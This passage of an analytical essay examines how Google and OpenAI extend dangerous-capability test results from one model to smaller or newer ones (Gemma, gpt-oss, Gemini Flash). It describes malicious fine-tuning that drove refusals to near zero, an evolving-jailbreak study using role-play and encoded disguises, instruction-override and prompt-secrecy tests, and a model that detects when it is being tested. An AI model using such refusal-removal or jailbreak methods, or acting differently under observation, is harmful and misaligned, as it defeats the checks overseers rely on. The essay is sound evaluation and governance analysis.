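Testing small models would also produce mostly uninformative results. Besides scoring below chance on GPQA Diamond, Gemma 3 1B solved 1.9% of LiveCodeBench. An expert red team would probably learn little about its potential for catastrophic harm beyond what can be inferred from those two scores. A developer required to test every size equally might run shallow tests on five models instead of thorough tests on the strongest. That would worsen the estimate of the strongest model's maximum capabilities, an estimate everyone relies on.

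The evidence that dangerous capabilities rise with general capability also supports the rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most capable of the four models in the hacking table, did best on both suites where any model solved a task. But this evidence mixes model generations and training methods, and the persuasion results partly contradict the trend.

Google already runs dozens of ordinary benchmarks on every Gemma size, and it could add automated tests of hacking and CBRN knowledge at little extra cost, since InterCode-CTF and multiple-choice questions need no human participants. Cost therefore doesn't explain the absence of these tests. Their scores would show whether the results of the expensive tests on the reference model hold for the other sizes.

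Google's other defence, that larger open models already exist, gets weaker as Gemma gets better for its size. Farabet and Warkentin advertised Gemma 3 as outperforming Llama 3 405B in preliminary human ratings while running on a single graphics card. If that ability were dangerous, many people who can't run a 405B model would have access to it through Gemma.

### The trouble with "often"

Google's wording is honest, since the inference often does work, but "often" provides no way to tell when it has failed. A testable version of the rule would name the reference model and require comparing it with the new model in each dangerous domain, using automated tests that take few resources to run. It would also specify how small the reference model's lead could become before the new model needed its own full evaluation.

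The improvement in science and mathematics is the closest Google has come to offering such a trigger. Google didn't say how large an improvement would be enough. Improvement over a predecessor is also the wrong comparison, because a model can improve enormously and remain well below the reference model, or improve slightly and overtake it.

A rule that holds "often" is consistent with any decision Google makes, and people outside the company see only the decision. A defender could reply that heuristics exist to guide judgement and that a fixed trigger would miss surprises. That's fair for Google's own staff, because they can see the scores and argue about them.

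### Gemma 4

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, does not repeat the rule. It states that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". If those evaluations include dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 4 itself, Google no longer needs the rule for this family, which would be an improvement. But neither the report nor the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, gives a dangerous-capability result for any size. A similar sentence on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, is about "infrastructure security protocols", not safety evaluations.

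Google does report that models of every size produced minimal violations of its content policies in text and image tests with safety filters turned off. It had earlier reported the same for Gemma 3, whose model card also covers a 270-million-parameter version, and acknowledged using only English prompts. It's good that these results cover every size, but they measure refusal behaviour rather than capability.

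The missing results matter more for Gemma 4 because it is much stronger than Gemma 3. The largest model's score rose from 42.4 to 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, and from 4 to 36 on Terminal Bench Hard, which tests command-line tasks. Some of this probably comes from a new mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, but users get that mode too. In 2025, Google ran special CBRN tests after a gain of about 8 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with about 42 points here. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, which Google designed for phones, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B.

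The 31B model would be a reasonable reference for the other four, since it leads on nearly every text benchmark. The next largest, the 26B-A4B, would not be a reasonable reference. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token. The 12B, which uses all of its parameters, scored higher on Terminal Bench Hard (18 to 14) and on a simulated telecom customer-service test (54.4 to 43.0), although it scored lower on GPQA Diamond. Multi-step tasks with tools resemble real hacking more than exam questions do, so a developer that ranked these two models by total size would probably pick the wrong reference for cyber risk.

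Testing the 31B can't show how E2B, E4B and 12B respond to harmful spoken requests, because those models accept audio and the 31B doesn't. Google's statement about policy violations mentions text and images but not audio.

### Refusals from one generation to the next

Google reported better content safety for both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 than for their predecessors. An independent study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), supports the claim for Gemma 4 but not for Gemma 3. Mitra attacked one model from each generation with a program that evolves jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The program starts with 400 harmful requests, tries disguises such as role-play and encoded text, and keeps the best attack of each type. A small Llama model judged the responses, and an attack counted as a success only if the target complied and its answer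 was harmful.

The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1 (7B), 19.0% against Gemma 2 (9B), 33.7% against Gemma 3 (12B) and 12.3% against Gemma 4 (31B). The original, unevolved requests also succeeded most often against Gemma 3, at 11.3%, compared with about 5% against each of the others.

Mitra ran the evolving attack only three times per model, and its success rate against Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. Every Gemma 3 run had a higher success rate than every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run. But with three runs per model, the p-value for a comparison of two models can't go below 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to divide the six results between them are this extreme. Mitra claims no statistical significance. The judge is also a weakness, since a larger model confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it reviewed, and the two agreed only weakly overall on what was harmful.

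Mitra tested a different size from each generation, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of generation. The results are still decent evidence that refusal behaviour doesn't improve steadily as models get newer and larger. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training, but can't rule out other changes as the cause. The averages also hide large differences between topics. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the success rate for cybercrime requests fell from 83.3% to 1.9%, while for misinformation it fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%.

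Attacks that Mitra evolved against one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If attacks also transfer poorly between sizes within a generation, which Mitra didn't test, replaying the jailbreaks that beat the largest model would make the smaller ones look safer than they are.

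## gpt-oss: fine-tuning tests on the larger model only

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained the larger model to be dangerous, as a malicious user might, which neither Meta nor Google had described doing for Llama 3 or Gemma. It made one version of the 120b that specialised in biology and another in hacking, but reported no such versions of the 20b. It concluded that neither 120b version reached the "High" threshold in its policy.

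Because the gpt-oss evaluation accounted for fine-tuning, it tested the larger model much better than the evaluations behind the Llama and Gemma clearances did. It still doesn't show whether the 120b's results are an upper bound for the 20b.

### What counts as High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

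In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category because biological weapons could do more damage than chemical ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In self-improvement, it must help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI also defines a higher level, "Critical", at which it requires safeguards even during development.

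OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two rounds of testing. In the first, OpenAI ran its automated tests on the ordinary 120b model, which did not reach the indicative thresholds for High in any category. In the second, it tested the adversarial versions. OpenAI did not make an adversarial version for self-improvement, because the model was not close to High in that category and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

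### Training the 120b to be dangerous

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could collect specialist data but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then played that attacker with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success.)

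They first trained the model not to refuse by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

The researchers then trained the model in each domain. For biology, they taught it to browse the web while it worked and gave it public datasets, material from experts, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, the kind of exercise Google had used on Gemma 2. They held back the professional-level challenges from training for the final test.

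OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent.

OpenAI made some substantial changes, including adding training data on debugging protocols, building a new troubleshooting test from protocols that aren't online, and replacing an outdated virology test. A reviewer objected that ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting published protocols, covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI refused to drop it from its criteria because it thought that would leave a major gap. None of the recommendations OpenAI describes concerns the 20b, though it doesn't describe eight of the eleven it turned down.

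### Results in biology

Fine-tuning made a large difference on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people usually gain only by doing the work, every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of the 80th-percentile PhD expert. None reached 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

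The models were worse at working out why an experiment had failed. They all scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA and below the 36.4% indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, the new test. The finding that the 120b is below High therefore relies heavily on troubleshooting results. That is defensible, since a novice with excellent written instructions can still fail at the bench, but it means that only one kind of weakness keeps the model below High.

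OpenAI also compared the trained 120b with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI runs on its own servers and had already rated below High. Wallace and colleagues found the 120b one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge and behind it on OpenAI's other biology tests. They tested a near-final copy of the model. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the trained 120b did about as well as o3 on average.

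Being roughly level with o3 is only somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology was probably not far above o3. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had published the system card for ChatGPT Agent, a model it was treating as High in biology.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models in general more dangerous. On most biology tests, at least one of three existing open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) came close to the fine-tuned 120b model. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned these three, so the comparison understates their capabilities and, if anything, exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

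This resembles Google's "negligible effect" argument for Gemma, but OpenAI used it alongside an absolute threshold. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to High without any single release looking important.

### Results in hacking

Training on hacking hardly improved the model's performance. Its score on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and was three points below o3's. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, and no model succeeded in any of them without help.

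Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general multi-step tasks, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more practice in one field added little. They also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

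Repeated attempts can also raise a model's success rate. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before reaching that number.

### From the 120b to the 20b

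Wallace and colleagues mention the smaller model only briefly, when they say they focus on "the more capable gpt-oss-120b". They call that model "gpt-oss" from then on, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily think they had tested both. The model card is more precise because it names the 120b in its threshold findings, but it contains no argument for extending them to the 20b. Meta, by contrast, explained why it thought its tests of large models applied to Llama 3.2.

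There is a decent argument for extending the larger model's test results to the smaller one. The two models were released together and have similar architectures, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes a single post-training process for both, similar to the one used for o4-mini. Differences in training are therefore less of a concern than with Llama 3.2. OpenAI also published general benchmark scores for both sizes, which allow a partial check that the larger model is more capable.

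The check needs some allowance for chance, because a different set of questions would have given slightly different scores. If a test has n questions, and the large and small models answer fractions p and q of them correctly, the standard error of the gap between them is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ].

A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The scores below are all at high reasoning effort, except possibly SimpleQA's, for which OpenAI doesn't specify the effort level.

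| Test | Questions | 120b | 20b | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 477 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics, with tools) | 30 | 97.9 | 98.7 | −0.8 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, no tools) | 198 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, with tools) | 198 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
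| SimpleQA (short factual questions, no browsing) | about 4,000 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 0.7 | 14 |

The 20b's lead on AIME is a quarter of one question, and the 120b's lead on SWE-bench is also well within noise. The standard 95% interval for the SWE-bench lead runs from about −4.5 to 7.9 points, so the smaller model could be somewhat better at fixing software or clearly worse.

There is no such doubt about SimpleQA. The gap on GPQA Diamond without tools is borderline but probably real. The formula treats the two models' answers as independent, but both models took the same test, and questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. Accounting for this makes the comparison more precise. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.4, for example, the standard error would fall to about 3.3 and the gap would be 2.6 standard errors.

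The 20b also got about half as many questions right as the 120b on PersonQA, a test of facts about people (15.5% versus 29.8%). It scored lower on health conversations (42.5 versus 57.6) and in all 14 languages of a translated general-knowledge exam.

Scores on reasoning and tool use vary much more. The 20b trailed by 13 points on a test of using software tools to serve retail customers, and by 10 on a code-editing test. So a smaller model can score well below a larger one even when a task depends little on stored knowledge. The larger model seems to score reliably higher where stored knowledge matters, but elsewhere the ranking depends on the task.

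The models' design suggests a reason. The 120b has more than five times as many parameters as the 20b, but both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 120b uses 5.1 billion and the 20b uses 3.6 billion, a ratio of 1.4. Each layer of the 120b has 128 blocks of parameters called experts, and each layer of the 20b has 32, but both use four at a time. The larger model therefore has much more room to store facts but does only somewhat more computation per token. Calling the 20b "six times smaller" exaggerates the difference for tasks that depend mainly on computation.

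Tools also make up for some missing knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the 120b's lead over the 20b shrank from 4.0 points without tools to 1.7 with them. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the trained model's improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. Both would presumably help the 20b too, and the browser might help it more than it helps the 120b. A browser is less useful on TroubleshootingBench, because the benchmark's protocols aren't online.

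Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the smaller model can outscore the larger one when it runs at a higher setting. On SWE-bench, the 20b scored 60.7 at high effort and the 120b scored 52.6 at medium effort, a gap of 2.5 standard errors. OpenAI ran its adversarial tests at the highest setting, which avoids this problem.

*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an outside comparison, contradicted OpenAI's ordering by ranking the 20b above the 120b on all ten of its tests, including programming, medicine and general knowledge. This is weak evidence. The researchers generally capped answers at 2,000 tokens, although the 20b uses more than 20,000 on an average AIME problem, and they averaged their own results with published ones. Their 120b scored only 66 on MMLU, where OpenAI reports 90. The 20b also led by exactly three points on nine of the ten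 tests, which is odd given how different the tests are. The study is more useful as an example of how poor elicitation can distort a ranking than as evidence of which model is stronger.

### Refusals

OpenAI did run its refusal tests on both models, and the smaller one was often worse. On the harder set of disallowed requests, the 120b avoided unsafe answers to 81.7% of illicit and violent requests and the 20b to 74.4%, so the 20b failed 40% more often (25.6% against 18.3%). The 20b was slightly better on non-violent hate, personal data and extremism. It was slightly worse on all four groups of known jailbreaks, by less than two points on each.

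The two models differed most in following the developer's instructions over the user's. In one test, the developer tells the model not to output a certain phrase and a user tries to trick it into outputting the phrase. The 120b followed the developer's instruction 90.9% of the time and the 20b 66.1%, so the smaller model failed nearly four times as often. A company that builds a service on the 20b and relies on written instructions to control its behavior would learn little from the 120b's score. However, the 20b was better at keeping its instructions secret from users (88.1% to 83.2%).

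These differences matter for people who use the models as released, but much less against someone willing to fine-tune them. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on only ten harmful examples collapsed refusals in several small open models.

### The same fine-tuning on both sizes

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fine-tuned from the original pair to label content according to a written policy, such as a website's moderation rules. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) extends the earlier worst-case findings to both new models, on the grounds that the new training contained no additional biological or cybersecurity data.

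That is a sensible inference for the larger safeguard model, which was fine-tuned from a model OpenAI had tested. The smaller one requires two inferences, first from the 120b to the 20b and then from the 20b to its fine-tuned version. The absence of hazardous new data supports only the second.

For this release, OpenAI also put both sizes through similar training and published scores from before and after. The training was harmless, but the results bear on whether a small model can gain more from fine-tuning than a large one, which the adversarial tests left open.

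| Content-labelling test | 120b before | 120b after | 20b before | 20b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, several policies at once | 32.5 | 46.3 | 32.1 | 43.6 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 80.4 | 82.9 | 78.7 | 82.9 |
| ToxicChat | 76.7 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 79.9 |

The 20b started behind the 120b on all three. After training, it was still behind on the hardest, level on the second and slightly ahead on ToxicChat. These differences are small and could be noise. Still, the 20b gained up to 1.7 points more than the 120b, which is enough to close a gap the size of the one on SWE-bench. It would barely reduce a gap like the one on SimpleQA, where the 120b's safeguard version still scored about twice as high as the 20b's (14.2% to 7.2%).

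The training affected the two models' refusals less evenly, and nobody could have predicted the 20b's changes from the 120b's. On jailbreaks that ask for help with non-violent crime, the 120b's safety score rose from 97.9% to 98.2%, while the 20b's fell from 96.0% to 91.6%. On disallowed requests for sexual content about minors, the 120b got worse and the 20b improved by ten points. The lower scores matter less than they would in a chatbot, because OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chat.

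### Does the 120b set a ceiling for both?

The obvious defence of OpenAI is that it had already tried to produce the worst case. If a well-funded team with some of the best training methods in the industry couldn't raise the 120b to High, an amateur is very unlikely to do so with the 20b.

To see what this defence assumes, write b(m) for model m's score before adversarial training and g(m) for what it gains. With L for the 120b and S for the 20b, the smaller model ends up ahead only if

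g(S) − g(L) > b(L) − b(S).

The fine-tuned 120b's score is a good upper bound for the 20b on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, but a doubtful one on tasks like SWE-bench. The 120b starts ten points ahead on the knowledge-heavy tasks, so the 20b would have to gain ten points more from the same training to catch up, and nothing OpenAI has published makes that plausible. On tasks like SWE-bench, the 120b starts less than two points ahead, and an ordinary difference in how the two models respond to training could close that gap.

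In hacking, where the 120b is least certain to be the more capable model, the 20b could have scored a few points higher and still been far below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues put existing models well below it, and none could complete a simulated attack alone. In biology the margin was much thinner, but the 120b is more likely to be ahead because knowledge counts for more. OpenAI's decision to release the 20b was therefore probably right in both domains. The least certain case is biology with a browser, where the margin is thin and tools help the smaller model catch up.

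The main argument against testing only the 120b is that the 20b costs less to use. The 20b needs only about 30% less computation per token, so it isn't dramatically cheaper to run for someone who already owns the hardware. But it needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, while the 120b needs a chip with 80, so many more people can experiment with it. If even one of them makes a dangerous version, people who couldn't have made it themselves can copy and run it.

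A fixed budget also pays for more training relative to the original on the smaller model. Training the 120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the 20b took a little over a tenth as many. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, which is about a quarter of the 120b's original training and roughly twice the 20b's. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. With a million dollars, an attacker could afford the computing to train a model like the 20b and would lack only the data and expertise.

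None of this shows that the 20b has a higher ceiling, since cheap fine-tuning attempts don't help if they all fall short. But under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the 120b's measured result doesn't count as a true ceiling. Wallace and colleagues list reasons their result may be too low, including that they used small training sets and simple tools and did no further pretraining, which could restore hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. They also name ease of fine-tuning as a risk factor that their scores don't measure.

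OpenAI could have settled much of this with modest extra effort. It already had the training data, environments and automated graders, and it had earlier run benchmarks on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. It could have measured g(S) directly by giving the 20b the same training and repeating only the automated tests. Even without that training, the 20b's scores on TroubleshootingBench and the professional hacking challenges would have been better evidence about dangerous abilities than scores on AIME or SWE-bench.

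### OpenAI's models since then

OpenAI's *Research* page lists nine releases between July and November 2026, and none is an open-weight model. Meanwhile, the company's strongest closed models have moved well beyond o3. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and other work at a fifth of the price.

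A result like Astra's can't be used to clear a smaller model in the same family. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. If OpenAI publishes the weights of a small model from this generation, it will need to test that model directly.

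## Gemini Flash: relying on the Pro model's results

Google also uses one model's results to clear another in Gemini, the family it runs on its own servers. It sells Gemini in tiers. Pro is the most expensive, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. Google doesn't publish parameter counts for these models, so outsiders can rank them only by tier, price and benchmark scores. Those rankings can differ because Google updates the tiers at different times. By the summer of 2026, the newest Flash model was months newer than the Pro model whose results Google used to clear it, and better at programming.

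| Model | Model card | Reference model | Google's reason | Tests for severe risk that Google reports on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3 Pro | Less capable | None |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 3.1 Pro | Less capable | None |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material gain relevant to severe risk | Hacking |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material gain in the risk domains | Hacking |
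| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | – | All domains |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | No material gain in the risk domains | None |

### What Google tested on the Pro models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests behind the first of these clearances. To test hacking, Google used challenges set at the level of an experienced security professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. For CBRN weapons, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and tried to get more from the model than an attacker could find on the web, but they found that it mostly saved time.

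Google measures such results against "critical capability levels" (CCLs), its capability thresholds for severe harm, and sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but it didn't reach any CCL.

Google partly inferred even this result from other models. It ran the full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then decided from general benchmarks and limited extra testing that the final version hadn't changed enough to need them again. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

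Google replaced this reference model with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), it was better at hacking than 3 Pro but still between the alert threshold and the CCL. It was below the alert threshold in every other domain. Google focused its evaluation on Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning, but tested hacking with and without it. Deep Think didn't improve the model's hacking, and its results were considerably worse after accounting for the cost of running it. A developer that tested only the mode with the best general reasoning could therefore have picked the wrong reference for cyber risk.

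In the same card, Google also relies on the alert thresholds to cover future models. If a frontier model stays below one, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. With A(d) for the alert threshold in domain d and T(d) for the CCL, the assumption holds if capability grows by less than

T(d) − A(d)

between rounds. This "safety buffer" is a different argument from the bounding assumption, because it allows the new model to be better than the tested one, as long as it isn't too much better. It offers no assurance about hacking, where both Pro models had already passed A(d).

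### "Less capable"

Gemini 3 Flash came out a month after 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues in one sentence that Google can rely on the results for Pro because Flash is "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". Google had stated the same rule for Gemma 3, but without naming the reference model.

Google's claim that Flash was "less capable" than 3 Pro was plausible, since the two models were close in age and Google built Flash on 3 Pro's "reasoning foundation". But the claim described a general ranking, and Google didn't say whether it also held for hacking, biology or persuasion. Persuasion is a particular worry because Gemini 1.0 Pro beat the larger Ultra in some of Google's persuasion tests.

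Google should also have checked 3 Flash separately for hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking, and Google reported that 3 Flash significantly outperformed it on a range of reasoning and multimodal benchmarks, so 3 Flash was probably at or near the threshold too. The card mentions no extra hacking tests, although Google later ran them on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier models had reached the threshold.

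Relying on the Pro model's results was safer for 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for high-volume work such as translation and classification. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) names 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, which it calls the "most generally capable model" at the time, as the reference and says assessments showed Flash-Lite to be less capable. Google had released the two models within weeks of each other, and they were two tiers apart.

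Google tested refusals separately on each new Flash and Flash-Lite model instead of relying on the Pro results. It ran automated content-safety tests on each model and compared it with an earlier model from the same tier.

### Flash overtakes Pro

By May 2026, Google could no longer simply call Flash less capable than Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) says the model "excels at agents and coding". Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) listed both Flash models and 3.1 Pro in one table.

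| Test | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 54.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 12 | 37 | 49 |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6 | 49.7 | 63.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| GDPVal-AA (professional work, Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 |
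| CharXiv (reading complex charts, no tools) | 83.3 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| MRCR (finding details in long texts, 128k tokens) | 84.9 | 77.3 | 91.8 |

3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every coding and agentic test here and lost only on MRCR. 3.6 Flash won on all of them. Some of the leads are small, and Google may have left out tests that favoured Pro, but the DeepSWE result isn't noise. Even if that test had only 100 tasks, the gap between 37% and 12% would be more than four standard errors. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points means an expected win rate of

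1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so the 384-point gap on GDPVal-AA means that judges would prefer 3.5 Flash's work to 3.1 Pro's about 90% of the time.

The description "less capable" was therefore false for coding and agentic work by May. The table includes no biology or chemistry tests, so it can't show whether Pro still led in those subjects.

Developers train models in two broad stages, and better training in the second can let a smaller model overtake an older, larger one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and larger models generally do better. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, often by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Such rewards work well for programming tasks because a program can automatically check whether the code works.

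As with the two gpt-oss models, the smaller model outperforms the larger one if its extra gain from training exceeds the larger one's initial advantage. But OpenAI released those two together after similar post-training, whereas Flash had months of extra work that 3.1 Pro did not. Llama 3.3 overtook the 405B model in mathematics in much the same way. Applying the new methods to 3.1 Pro might well make it the stronger model again, but that wouldn't make its old test results any more informative about the new Flash.

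Google doesn't explain how much of the improvement came from post-training. Newer data may have contributed, since 3.6 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, the month after Google released 3.1 Pro. The tests on Pro couldn't have covered anything Flash learned from later material.

### Which models the framework requires Google to test

Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, requires a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

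The second condition matters a lot for Flash. Under the process Google DeepMind described for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance was enough to require a further risk assessment. 3.5 Flash's lead on DeepSWE would very likely count as material under that wording. Under the new wording, Google can accept that the model is much better at programming and still decide that the old safety argument holds.

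The change makes sense because a model might get far better at reading charts without coming any closer to a dangerous threshold, and a full assessment would then waste the testers' time. But under the new condition, Google has to judge how a dangerous-capability test would turn out before deciding whether to run it. The framework says Google "may" run lighter versions of these tests to inform that judgement, though it doesn't require this.

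The case for relying on the Pro model's results also depends on whether a Flash model is a new model or a version of an old one. Google counts two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come primarily from the same "foundational training run". It describes 3.5 Flash as "based on" 3 Flash, which was "based on" 3 Pro, but doesn't explain what "based on" means. If Google pretrained Flash separately, or distilled it into a smaller network, Flash looks more like a new model. It would also meet the framework's definition of a frontier model, because its general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". It would then need a full assessment before release.

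Under the framework, Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the last one it released. This prevents a series of small improvements, each immaterial on its own, from adding up to a large untested change. Google applied this rule to 3.6 Flash, which it compared with 3.1 Pro instead of 3.5 Flash.

### From general capability to specific risks

Google says it cleared 3.5 Flash because the model has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases "with respect to Frontier Safety" compared with 3.1 Pro. For 3.6 Flash, Google refers to "the domains outlined in our Frontier Safety Framework".

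In principle, the new wording clearly improves on "less capable", because CCLs apply to particular domains and the comparison should too. A Flash model that is better at spreadsheets and worse at virology can still inherit a biology clearance. The new wording also allows for small increases in capability, which is reasonable when the reference model is well below the threshold.

A claim of "no material increase" in a risk domain is harder for outsiders to check, though. A reader could refute "less capable" with a table of public benchmarks, but refuting this claim would require Flash's and Pro's scores in that domain and some idea of what Google considers material. The cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash include neither. The 3.6 Flash card also still calls 3.1 Pro the "most generally capable model", alongside a table in which 3.6 Flash outperforms it throughout.

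Google did run extra tests in hacking, where coding skill is most likely to matter and the safety buffer was already used up. It found both Flash models below the CCL. These tests are much better evidence than an inference from Pro's results, although Google reports only the conclusion.

It reports no such check on the ability to automate AI research, another of the framework's domains, yet 3.6 Flash led 3.1 Pro by 21 points on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The conclusion was probably right, because the CCLs in this domain are very demanding (the higher one requires a model to automate the work of any Google team that improves AI). But MLE-Bench is closely related to this domain, so the argument that nothing material had changed should have included the 21-point lead.

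A lower price can also make a model more useful to an attacker, even if the model is no more skilled. Google DeepMind bases its cyber assessment on how far a model could reduce the cost of a major attack, and it counted Deep Think's running costs against that reduction. 3.1 Pro cost $12 per million output tokens, and 3.5 Flash cost $9. If the two were equally good at hacking and used the same number of tokens, an attacker would get more from Flash for the same money. The effect is probably small, because skilled labour costs much more than tokens in most attacks.

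### Gemini 3.7 Flash, tested on its own

Google stopped relying on 3.1 Pro in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a full assessment of Flash itself. Flash's scores had risen again, from 48.6% to 65.3% on DeepSWE and from 76.1% to 82.1% on LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks.

3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not, but it didn't reach any CCL. Expert red-teamers found a modest benefit over web searches, and some got accurate, actionable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google judged the model to be below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. 3.7 Flash was also better than 3.1 Pro at situational awareness, which means finding and using information about its own circumstances. It could detect when it was being tested but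 couldn't get around the test's restrictions.

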